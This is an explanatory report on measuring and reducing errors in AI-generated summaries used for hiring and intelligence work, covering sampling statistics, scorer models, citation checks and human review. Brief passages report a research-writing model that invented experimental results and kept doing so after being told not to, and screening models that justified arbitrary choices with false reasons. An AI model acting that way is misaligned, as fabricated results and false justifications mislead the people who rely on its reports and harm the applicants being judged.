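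Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster. One bad scan or confusing career can cause several errors in the same summary. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 20,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. Errors scattered at random would affect about 180 summaries, while errors in groups of five would affect 40. The figure of 18 per cent would then be too high, but each of those 40 people would have five errors in their summary.

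Clustering has the opposite effect on the upper bound, which becomes too low. Twenty claims from one easy file provide less information than 20 claims from different files. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims per summary and ρ measures how strongly errors within a summary are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (each summary is entirely right or entirely wrong). With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 claims give as much information as about 103 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 2.9 per cent. With ρ = 1, they give as much as 15, and the bound is 18 per cent.

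Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test that finds no errors, so it is safer to count summaries than claims. To show that no more than about 1 per cent of summaries contain an error, they need 300 error-free summaries. At the 12 minutes per file assumed earlier, just reading the files would take 60 hours. Sixty error-free summaries give an upper bound of 5 per cent, which may be enough for a low-stakes use.

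The same arithmetic applies to each difficult group. If ten summaries of translated reports contain no errors, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Testers who find errors should report a range as well as a rate. For example, 3 faulty summaries in 300 is a rate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

### Repeating the runs

A model can write a different summary of the same file each time, because the software usually picks words with some randomness. An invention that appears in one run out of five will be absent from a single test run 80 per cent of the time, and from all of five runs 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The testers should therefore run each file several times, with the settings that staff will use. Mehri and colleagues set the randomness to zero and generated each summary once, so their study didn't measure variation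 between runs. Summarising each of 30 files ten times still gives a sample of only 30 files.

Consistency is a separate property from faithfulness, and it matters most when the system gives scores. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, made ten copies of one résumé and asked three models to score them out of 100 for a job as an associate product manager in India. They did this with the job description alone, then with a profile of a multinational company added, then with a profile of a start-up. These are the average scores for the same résumé:

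| Model | Job description only | With multinational | With start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 69.4 | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT | 50.5 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemini | 72.8 | 76.7 | 73.6 |

Adding a company profile raised GPT's average score by more than 25 points. Varshney and Ganuthula interpret the change as adaptation to the employer, but that seems doubtful, since profiles of two very different companies produced nearly the same increase. If a recruiter included the profile when scoring some applicants but not others, the same person would pass a cut-off of 60 with the profile and fail without it.

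The study is too small and too flawed to show how large such swings usually are. The prompt asked for scores for ten résumés attached to one chat, so the ten copies were not independent runs, and the jump might partly reflect a difference between chats. One of the three human recruiters used for comparison gave every applicant zero in some later conditions. Some of the statistics are also wrong. For one comparison of the models, the paper reports an F value of 3.83 with a p-value of 0.344 and finds no significant difference. With the stated degrees of freedom, that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.034, which would normally count as significant. Scoring one résumé repeatedly is still a good idea, provided each copy gets its own session.

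A consistent system can be consistently wrong, of course. The model that rated all 72 students conscientious could hardly have been more consistent.

### Retesting after a change

A new model or prompt can remove one kind of error and introduce another. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, first gave GPT-4o a prompt without examples, and it described events from earlier hospital visits as part of the current one. They then added three similar cases to the prompt as examples. After such a change, an organisation should rerun its difficult files to see whether old errors have returned, and draw a new random sample to measure the error rate again.

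The customer may not control when the system changes. At the hospital that Mehri and colleagues studied, the software vendor chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not replace it. Each test record should therefore include the exact model version, prompt, settings and date. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* gives only the name "gpt-4o" and the month of use for one of its commercial models, and concedes that this makes its results hard to reproduce.

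### When a second model can do the scoring

Checking thousands of claims by hand takes a lot of work, so testers may want a second model to do it. This is reasonable once people have scored a few hundred claims themselves and can measure how often the model agrees with them. Zhang and colleagues compared five models with a human annotator on 492 sentences. The best, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29 per cent.

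A scoring model with an error rate of 10 per cent is too inaccurate for counting rare errors. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false and the model is right 90 per cent of the time about both true and false claims, it will flag 9 of the false claims and 99 of the 990 true ones. Anyone who took those 108 flags at face value would report an error rate of 10.8 per cent, when the real one is 1 per cent.

If the testers know how often the scorer catches false claims and how often it flags true ones, they can correct for this:

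error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a scorer catches 90 per cent of errors, wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct claims, and flags 108 of 1,000 claims in total. The estimated error rate is then (0.108 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 1 per cent. But if the testers mistakenly put the false-alarm rate at 9 per cent, the estimate becomes 2.2 per cent. The scorer is more useful for choosing which claims to check, because people who check only the 108 flagged claims will find nine of the ten errors with about a ninth of the work.

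To measure those two rates, people have to label a random sample of the claims the scorer passed as well as those it flagged, without seeing its verdicts. They should do this for each type of error, since in *DIAL-SUMMER* GPT-5 was good at detecting distorted viewpoints but only moderately good at detecting words attributed to the wrong speaker. Omissions need particular care, because models in the experiment by Fox and colleagues often failed to detect missing facts. Giving the scorer the claim sheet should help by providing a list of facts to look for.

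Models may also favour their own writing. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded each model's scores for its own summaries, and an organisation can guard against this bias by choosing a scorer from a different developer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by a team at the software company Vectara, reports that the scorer's judgements improved substantially when it was shown examples of hallucinations that people had already labelled.

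### Why a published score is not enough

In the most detailed recent comparison, Liu and colleagues compared human summaries of five collections of documents with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two Chinese models. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness and informativeness, while those by GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence.

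Vectara ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising articles. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* copies Vectara's May figures of 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The test set contains more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents buyers from checking how much they resemble résumés.

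These scores can help an organisation decide which models to try, but they can't predict, even roughly, the error rate on its own documents. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ran from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Only two of the studies tested the system on data from outside the institutions that developed it. If results vary that much within medicine, there is little reason to expect a score measured on articles to hold for documents about job applicants.

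Résumés are full of arbitrary facts about strangers, often written in fragments. Classified reports may contain code names, partial intercepts and sources that contradict each other. Public benchmarks cannot include classified material, so an agency has to run its own test on a system approved for that material, with staff cleared to read it. Invented reports can supplement the real ones, but they are likely to be tidier.

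Published numbers can also change when the model doesn't. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2 to 2 per cent in about three hours. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance.

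### Whether the recommendation is right

A recommendation can be wrong even when the summary it is based on is completely faithful. To test recommendations, an employer needs pairs of applicants for whom the right answer is known. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such pairs.

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions and had models list the required and preferred qualifications in each. For every job, a model wrote a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements. It then made a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and a weaker version by removing the same number of required ones. One applicant in each pair therefore had all the other's qualifications and at least one more. The researchers asked nine models to choose the better applicant or abstain, and measured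 the share of correct choices. The table gives results for six of these models. The ranges cover results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Failures that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% |
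| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% |

The last column matters as much as the others. Llama 3.1 8B made more correct choices than the larger Llama when the applicants were one qualification apart, but when it failed, it usually chose the weaker applicant. Averaged over all the pairs, it chose the weaker applicant about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the larger model, which usually abstained when it failed. A recruiter can deal with an abstention in a few minutes, whereas a wrong choice can deprive an applicant of an interview and will probably go unnoticed.

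Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs with equal qualifications, where the right response was to abstain. The résumés differed in wording and in details that suggested race or gender. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99 per cent of these pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 per cent. When the models had to choose, white men had the lowest selection rates, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with a false reason that a recruiter could detect only by checking the résumés, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

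The same models would probably score lower in real hiring. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Real applicants are also rarely so easy to rank, since one may have the better degree and the other more experience. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't cover the newest systems.

The method will still be useful when the results are out of date, because an employer can apply it to its own vacancies. Castleman and colleagues gave the models full résumés rather than summaries. An employer whose software scores summaries should run each pair of résumés through the whole process, including the summarizing step, so that the test also catches summaries that leave out the qualification that made one applicant stronger.

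### Comparing the system with people

Staff who summarise files by hand also make mistakes, so the system's error rate means little until the organisation knows the staff's. Medical studies that compare the two have reached different conclusions.

Mehri and colleagues compared 292 doctor-written summaries of hospital stays with GPT-4o's summaries of the same stays. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. The model's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. These differences offset each other, so the total scores did not differ significantly. However, both clinicians trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5 per cent of cases and the model's in only 85.3 per cent. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1 per cent). In screening, such failures matter more than the average score, because each person would have only one summary.

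Golchini and colleagues found the opposite in 99 emergency cases. Doctors rated one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o at 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and those by emergency doctors at 3.40. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38. But the comparison may have been unfair to the doctors. The reviewers checked both sentences against notes from an earlier hospital stay, which were the only information the model had. The doctor who wrote the original sentence was treating the patient, so anything learned at the bedside could have looked like an error. The researchers removed 12 cases in which the two sentences gave different reasons for the visit, but smaller differences may have remained.

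Liu and colleagues report that people often add background knowledge to a summary, and that a strict comparison with the source counts it as hallucination even when it is true. On a collection of science news, human-written summaries scored below the models' average when automatic fact-checking methods compared them only with the source, but their scores recovered when the methods used outside evidence. A recruiter who knows that a certain certificate takes two years to earn might add that to a profile. The employer has to decide whether to allow such additions and then apply the same rule to staff and software.

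For a fair baseline, staff should therefore get the same files and instructions as the system. Several of them should summarise a random part of the test set in the time they normally have, since unlimited time would set an unrealistic standard. The testers should then correct spelling and grammar in both sets of summaries, because errors can reveal which ones people wrote. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, reviewers associated missing words and choppy sentences with human authors. After these corrections, the testers mix the two sets and score them against the same claim sheets.

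The comparison should cover the pattern of errors as well as their number. Recruiters have different habits, so an applicant whom one misjudges might do better with another employer or on another day. A model that misreads foreign qualifications may make the same mistake with every applicant who has one. It could make fewer errors than the staff overall and still be the worse choice for those applicants. Testers therefore need separate results for the difficult files.

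## Building the check: software limits and human review

Once an organisation knows how often its system makes mistakes, it has to reduce them and decide who will catch the rest. Software can prevent or flag some errors with little effort, but every method misses others. People therefore still have to compare summaries with source files, and somebody has to decide which summaries to check.

### Quoting instead of writing

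Software can copy passages from a résumé word for word and arrange them under headings such as "payroll" and "languages", without a model writing anything. This avoids inventing a certificate or overstating "basic Spanish". The result is longer and choppier than a written profile, so it takes the recruiter longer to read.

Even if a generative model picks the passages, ordinary code should copy them, because models asked for exact quotations sometimes alter or invent them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI-written reviews of research papers recorded five such cases. If a model supplies a quotation, code can search the source file for it and accept only an exact match. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* used a looser check on the titles of cited papers, also accepting any that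 were more than 85 per cent similar to a title the software had retrieved. That is sensible for titles, but the same check would accept the port agent's sentence about the 12 crates with "possibly" removed, because that version is 92 per cent similar to the original.

Exact copying doesn't prevent omissions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary made entirely of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning. If the software copied the agent's sentence about the crates but not the next one, "I did not see them opened", the reader would be misled even though every word on the screen was genuine.

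Software can also pick the wrong passage. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways to repair an answer that contains an unsupported claim: delete the claim, replace it with a sentence from the source, or have a model rewrite it. Deletion left the fewest hallucinations, according to the models that judged the results, but in one example it removed a correct detail along with a wrong date. Replacement kept more text, but in one example it put a sentence about the menu in place of a claim about ambiance.

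Quoting a two-page résumé is usually better than summarizing it, since there is little to condense. A summary is easier to justify when the material is too long or repetitive to quote, such as a month of intercepted messages.

### Retrieving the right documents

If a model does write the summary, the organisation can limit it to named documents. Software searches these documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested this on 213 prescriptions. The model hallucinated on 42 of them without reference material, and on 10 when given information from the drugs' package inserts. Eight of those ten errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, where the model had to combine information from several inserts.

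Retrieval helps a recruiter less than it helps an intelligence analyst, because a whole résumé fits in the prompt. An analyst may have thousands of reports, so the search determines which ones go into the prompt.

In The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the US National Security Agency's technical journal, researchers at the agency and several partner institutions compared three search methods on 120 complex questions and about 11 million web pages. One method matched words, another compared embeddings, and the third matched words after adding related terms to the questions and documents. GPT-4o wrote a summary from the 20 best passages each method found. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B then judged which of two summaries was better. Both models tended to favour whichever summary came first, so the researchers had them judge each pair in both orders and counted a win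 only when the same summary won twice.

| Comparison | GPT-4o's verdicts | Mixtral's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings against word matching | 56 to 22, 42 ties | 56 to 25, 39 ties |
| Related terms against embeddings | 37 to 29, 54 ties | 46 to 27, 47 ties |
| Word matching: ranked against shuffled passages | 31 to 28, 61 ties | 34 to 36, 50 ties |

Plain word matching did clearly worse than embeddings, while the order of the 20 passages made little difference. But the judges chose the better summary, which doesn't show that its claims were true. The researchers had no human-written summaries to compare with, and web pages about funeral costs and dogs' teeth differ a good deal from intelligence reports.

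The team also built a prototype for searching large sets of documents. It could find a flight's departure time when one document contained the answer. It had more trouble with requests such as listing every product mentioned in the documents, because the search might miss some references or find more text than the model could process at once. Splitting the text into batches can also keep the model from connecting person A with person C when one report links A to B and a report in another batch links B to C. An analyst who asks whether any report mentions a ship should therefore not treat "none found" as evidence that no such report exists.

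According to the article, retrieved text also does not necessarily reduce hallucinations. A model can be given the evidence and still not keep to it. The prescription study found a large reduction, but the inserts it used contained the facts the model needed.

### Source links that don't support the claim

A source link takes the reader from a claim to the passage said to support it, which can cut the time to check the claim to seconds. It also makes some errors look better supported. In the payroll example, the software could link "Led a payroll team of six" to the line in the transcript that reads "My manager led a team of six." The passage is real and most of its words match the claim, so a reader has to read the whole sentence to notice that the manager led the team.

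Such mismatches happen partly because the linked source isn't necessarily where the model got the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the claim, and as faithful if the model actually used that passage to produce the claim. A model can write something from memory and then attach a passage that happens to fit. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes van Dort and Heuss's analysis of one fairly small model, which chose its citations by shallow rules of thumb while producing the answer by a separate process.

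Up to 57 per cent of citations in RAG answers may be attached after the fact, according to earlier research cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The figure needs caution because *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), which reproduced an existing test for such citations, had to add a control that the original test lacked.

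Correctness matters more than faithfulness in screening. An applicant whose résumé lists basic Spanish is not harmed if the model guessed "basic Spanish" and found the line afterwards. But a model that guesses first and looks for a source later may also attach a plausible-looking link to an invented claim, and readers may trust the claim because of the link. Earlier work cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that sources fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the statements citing them, and that people find a text more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the citations support it.

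The Next Wave's researchers are developing a display that helps analysts check a summary after the model has written it. Separate software extracts the assertions from both the summary and the source, then matches them. The display colours direct matches green, matches in meaning purple, and unmatched assertions yellow. It leaves unused parts of the source uncoloured, so an analyst can also look for omissions.

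The purple category needs the most care. The software finds these matches by comparing embeddings, which are likely to be similar for sentences that differ only in the word "possibly" or in saying 12 crates instead of 21. The design is promising but unproven, because The Next Wave gives no figures for how many hallucinations the display catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

Whichever method an organisation uses, the screen should show each claim beside its source passage, including the sentences before and after that passage. The reader then has to decide whether the passage supports every part of the claim. For example, the passage "Member of the payroll team" does not support the claim "Ran pay for 140 staff", even though both are about payroll.

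### Prompt rules

A prompt rule takes almost no effort to add, and résumés rewritten under Takano's rule contained far fewer errors. Results elsewhere are less encouraging, and the rule's wording seems to matter.

A general request for accuracy can backfire. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study of 4,900 chatbot summaries of scientific texts. Six of the ten models systematically exaggerated the original claims, for instance by changing "was effective in this study" to "is effective", and the models exaggerated more often when asked to be accurate. Takano's rule instead named the forbidden changes, such as replacing a qualifier with a stronger one. That may explain its better result, although nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same task.

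Even a specific prohibition can fail when another part of the process requires the missing information. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system in which one model wrote research papers and another reviewed them. When the reviewer asked for more experiments, the writer often invented the results. It tended to continue even after the researchers told it not to invent data, unless they gave it enough real results to report. Required fields on a profile form may create similar pressure.

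Splitting a task into smaller requests may reduce hallucinations. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* compared ways of prompting a model to write hospital reports. When the prompts asked for one section at a time, 7 of 488 phrases were hallucinations (1.4 per cent), compared with 16 of 252 (6.3 per cent) for a single prompt. The other strategies produced 84 hallucinations in the remaining 450 phrases (18.7 per cent). An employer could likewise ask a model separately about dates, qualifications and languages, though this would take more requests per résumé.

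### Fixed rules and the Grounded Optimization study

Some checks don't need a generative model. Code can list every number, date, company and certificate in a summary and flag those that don't appear in the source file. In the payroll example, this would catch the wrong start year (2019) and the mention of SAP software. It would miss the other four errors. "Speaks Spanish" and "a team of six" use words from the file, and the remark about commitment contains no name or number. The payment record was left out of the summary, so there is nothing to flag.

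Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, combined such checks with prompt rules and a second model. They used 25 synthetic résumés with 42 jobs in total, and had models rewrite them for five job advertisements designed to provoke false claims. One advertisement, for example, asked for experience with both Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Their defence has five layers:

1. The prompt lists when certain technologies became available, so that the model doesn't add a 2022 tool to a job that ended in 2019.
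2. Code compares the cloud services in the original and rewritten versions of each job. If a new provider appears, the code restores the original text and asks for another attempt.
3. Code counts the jobs and bullet points and rejects a version that has lost a job or more than one bullet point from any job.
4. Prompt rules forbid changes to companies and education, and tell the model to preserve the bullet points.
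5. A second model compares the rewritten résumé with the original and accepts or rejects it. If this model breaks down, the system treats the result as a rejection.

Four automatic detectors then counted errors. The table shows the total for all 25 résumés, first with none of the layers and then with all five. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's output is.

| Model and temperature | Technology too new for the job | New cloud provider | Changed company or job title | All detected errors |
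|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0 | 7 → 1 | 55 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 62 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 | 20 → 1 | 106 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 134 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 19 → 1 | 88 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 111 → 3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1.0 | 8 → 4 | 36 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 45 → 6 |

The second layer uses the same code as the detector and removes whatever the detector would have counted, so the zeros for cloud providers are not evidence that the layer works. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge this and plan to check the results with an independent method. The shared code recognises a provider only by name or by at least two of its services, so a model could add one Amazon service without mentioning Amazon, and both the layer and the detector would miss it.

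The drop in anachronisms is better evidence, but the anachronism detector uses a list of release dates, as the first layer does. If the lists overlap, the models may only have learned from the prompt which words to avoid. An invented skill also passes this check if the technology already existed.

The fabrication detector is the weakest. It checks only for changed companies and job titles, so it would miss an invented certificate or an invented claim to have cut costs by 90 per cent. In the first test with all five layers, it flagged two job titles that Indukuri and Agrawal consider probable false alarms. Their example is a change from "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst", but a recruiter who needs someone to lead a team might well consider that change a real error.

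With GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, the prompt rules in the fourth layer produced no detected errors on their own, slightly better than all five layers together. Even if the detectors were perfect, finding no errors in 25 résumés would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 11 per cent of résumés containing errors (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researchers did not test the prompt rules alone on the other models or at higher temperatures, so it is unclear how much the other layers contributed there.

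Lists of forbidden words also need constant upkeep. The list for cloud services has 257 entries but, as Indukuri and Agrawal point out, it doesn't cover SAP, so the payroll assistant's imaginary software would have passed. The list of dates bars RAG from any job before 2022, but researchers introduced it in 2020, so someone who used it in 2021 could appear to be lying. Comparing the summary with the source file is simpler and avoids both problems, so it is the check to build first for screening.

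### A second model as checker

A second model can detect errors of meaning that fixed rules miss, such as a profile that attributes the manager's team to the applicant. Most of the recent evidence comes from models that look for mistakes in scientific papers, which is harder than checking a one-page profile.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a team that combines several checkers will get the false alarms of each. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a model found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. People also checked 316 mistakes it reported in other papers and confirmed 83 per cent of them.

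Small errors are harder for both models and people to spot. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the three best systems caught between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtlest planted errors, and the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. An organisation should therefore test its checker on subtle errors, such as dropped qualifiers, as well as on blatant ones, such as invented employers.

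A checker can also flag far too much. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gave a model 138 answers that people had judged free of hallucinations, and the model flagged 73 of them. When the researchers cut each answer down to its core, it flagged only 32. This is a reason to give a checker one claim at a time, without the surrounding prose. Even then, people have to sort through the flags. *Factored Verification* (2023), which describes an early claim-by-claim method, estimated that about a third of the hallucinations the method reported were false alarms. But the method's comments also drew the researchers' attention to subtle errors that they would probably have missed.

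As in testing, a second model works best for pointing people to doubtful claims. The claims it doesn't flag are still unverified, so reviewers should never shorten their own check because the model found no problems.

### Permission to answer "not stated"

A form should let the model write "not stated" in every box so that it doesn't have to invent an answer. Testers also have to mark "not stated" as correct when the file doesn't contain the information. *Trial Files*, a project that summarises clinical trials, scored its summaries this way. If an abstract left out a detail, a statement that the detail was not reported counted as accurate.

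Allowing a model to answer "not stated" creates a new kind of omission, because the model may give that answer when the information is on the second page. It can also harm applicants if a recruiter or a scoring program treats "not stated" as "no". When a missing answer would lead to rejection, someone should check the source file and, if the answer isn't there, ask the applicant.

### Who checks, and what they read first

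A human reviewer must be able to open the whole source file and understand it, because the summary alone is not enough to correct factual errors. For the Chinese ship, the reviewer needed access to the manifest and enough technical knowledge to tell what the goods were for. If no single person has both, two people have to check together.

The checker also needs enough time. If the file takes 12 minutes and the summary takes one, a person who checks for six hours a day can handle about 27 cases. A manager who assigns 100 has in effect decided that most of them will go unchecked, and should say so. The record should name the checker, because the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance, so checkers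 should know the error rates from the organisation's own tests.

The checker should read the source file and write down the main facts and a provisional decision before opening the summary. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before they see it. Reading the file first also makes omissions easier to notice, because the checker knows what the summary should contain.

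The method reduces the bias but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not change how often they switched wrongly, which stayed at about 7 per cent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. A checker who changes a provisional decision should therefore have to name the passage in the source file that justifies the change.

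The process must stop at the checkpoint until the checker approves the summary. Until then, hiring software can't calculate a score or send a rejection, and an intelligence draft can't go out in the standard format. Any checker, however junior, should be able to stop a case, but only someone who has seen the source file should be able to restart it. The organisation also needs a rule for when time runs out. It could have a person read the original documents, much as Indukuri and Agrawal's software falls back on the original résumé text when repeated attempts fail.

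### Claims that always need a check

A checker with limited time should begin with claims that could change the decision. In hiring, these are the required qualifications, the dates that determine length of experience, any claim to have managed people, and every reason given for rejection. For an intelligence report, they include who or what was involved, where and when, how many, and how sure the source was. Both lists also include any claim without a source link and any conclusion that combines several documents.

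Two hospital studies illustrate why an organisation should adapt such a list to its own test results. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) reports errors in nine of 11 AI drafts, with 19 hallucinations and one omission. Ten of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's care, including five of the six fabrications. Stanford University (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern for another tool. Doctors who gave feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25 per cent and hallucinations in 2 per cent.

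The tools may really differ that much, but the method of checking probably contributed to the difference. Nakano and Imura compared each statement in the draft with the patient's records, which tends to miss omissions. A list of claims to check has the same weakness, so it needs a second part with questions about the source file, such as "Does the résumé show any payroll results that the summary leaves out?"

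### What a second reader adds

Takano removed 54.5 per cent of dropped qualifiers. If a reader catches faulty summaries at the same rate, then out of 100 the number left is

100 × (1 − 0.545) ≈ 45

A second reader with the same catch rate, whose misses are unrelated to the first reader's, leaves

100 × (1 − 0.545)² ≈ 21

The second figure is optimistic because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose that 25 of the 100 faults are too subtle for either reader to notice, and that both readers find the other 75 equally easy. Each reader must then catch about 73 per cent of those 75 to catch 54.5 in total. Together they miss about 6 of the 75 and all 25 subtle ones, about 31 in all.

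A second reader is most useful when they work differently from the first. One could start from the source file and the other from the summary. Or one could be a recruiter and the other someone who has done the job. Neither should see the other's verdict before finishing.

Two independent readers also make it possible to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose they check the same 200 summaries. The first finds 24 faulty ones, the second finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reader has caught half of the first reader's 24, so the 20 faults on the second list are probably about half of the total:

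24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Together the two readers found 32 faults, so about eight remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If both readers tend to miss the same faults, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

### Random review of rejected cases

None of these checks reaches the rejected pile unless someone deliberately takes files from it. The reviewer should choose them at random, because hand-picked borderline cases would exclude the good applicant whose summary made her look hopeless. If a share p of the rejected files have faulty summaries, a sample of 30 contains at least one with probability

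1 − (1 − p)³⁰

A random sample of 30 files has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one faulty summary if 10 per cent of the summaries are faulty, but only a 26 per cent chance if 1 per cent are. Reviewing 30 files at 12 minutes each takes six hours, which is a modest amount of time for discovering a serious problem. Detecting a 1 per cent fault rate calls for a sample of about 300, as in the test before launch.

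The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who catches 54.5 per cent of faults has an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first case and a 15 per cent chance in the second. A clean sample of 30 can therefore rule out a disastrous system, but it can't show that few people were wrongly rejected.

A simulation of the US food-assistance programme supports checking cases that software hasn't flagged. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), AI flagged payments that might be wrong and people reviewed them. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. At 100 per cent, 21 did. Keeping the rate at 60 per cent but adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised the number to 25. Payment errors differ from faulty profiles, and nobody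 has run a comparable study on rejected job applicants.

Every correction should go into a log, whether it came from a checker, a random review or an applicant. Each entry should record the original claim, the corrected version, the passage that supports the correction, the type of error, the model version and whether the decision changed. If the log shows that the system has misread ten qualifications from the same country, rather than just one, the employer should stop using it for applicants with qualifications from that country and reopen earlier rejections.

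A log records only the errors that people caught, so corrections could fall because the model improved or because tired checkers missed more errors. To tell the difference, a manager can plant known errors in practice summaries, which must stay out of real decisions, and count how many the checkers find.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Medical studies partly support the objection that an AI summary is pointless if someone still has to read the source file. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned doctors to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, and 17 completed the trial. Editing took about a minute less for discharge summaries and nearly a minute more for the shorter referral letters, but neither difference was statistically significant. The edited documents were generally better than those doctors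 wrote alone, and the unedited drafts were the worst.

Other studies found large time savings. At Nakano and Imura's hospital, median writing time, including corrections, fell from 23 to 10 minutes, though the staff timed themselves and the study had no control group. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that doctors who edited drafts needed 43 per cent of the usual time.

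Staff impressions are a poor guide to which result applies. In the Stanford trial, more than 65 per cent of doctors thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant, according to TechTarget.

All these studies compare editing a draft with writing a document that the doctors had to produce anyway. A recruiter can simply read the résumé and write nothing, so there is less time to save. The doctors in real hospitals had also often met the patient, whereas a recruiter has to learn every fact from the file. A thorough check can take far longer than reading. Clinical Trials Arena reported on research in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI summary.

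The usual reply is that checkers can concentrate on the claims that decide the outcome. In the earlier example, reading the full files of 1,000 applicants took 200 hours. Suppose instead that a recruiter reads each summary in a minute and uses source links to check four decisive claims at 30 seconds each:

1,000 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) minutes = 50 hours

Reviewing 30 randomly chosen rejected files brings the total to 56 hours, still little more than a quarter of the time needed to read everything.

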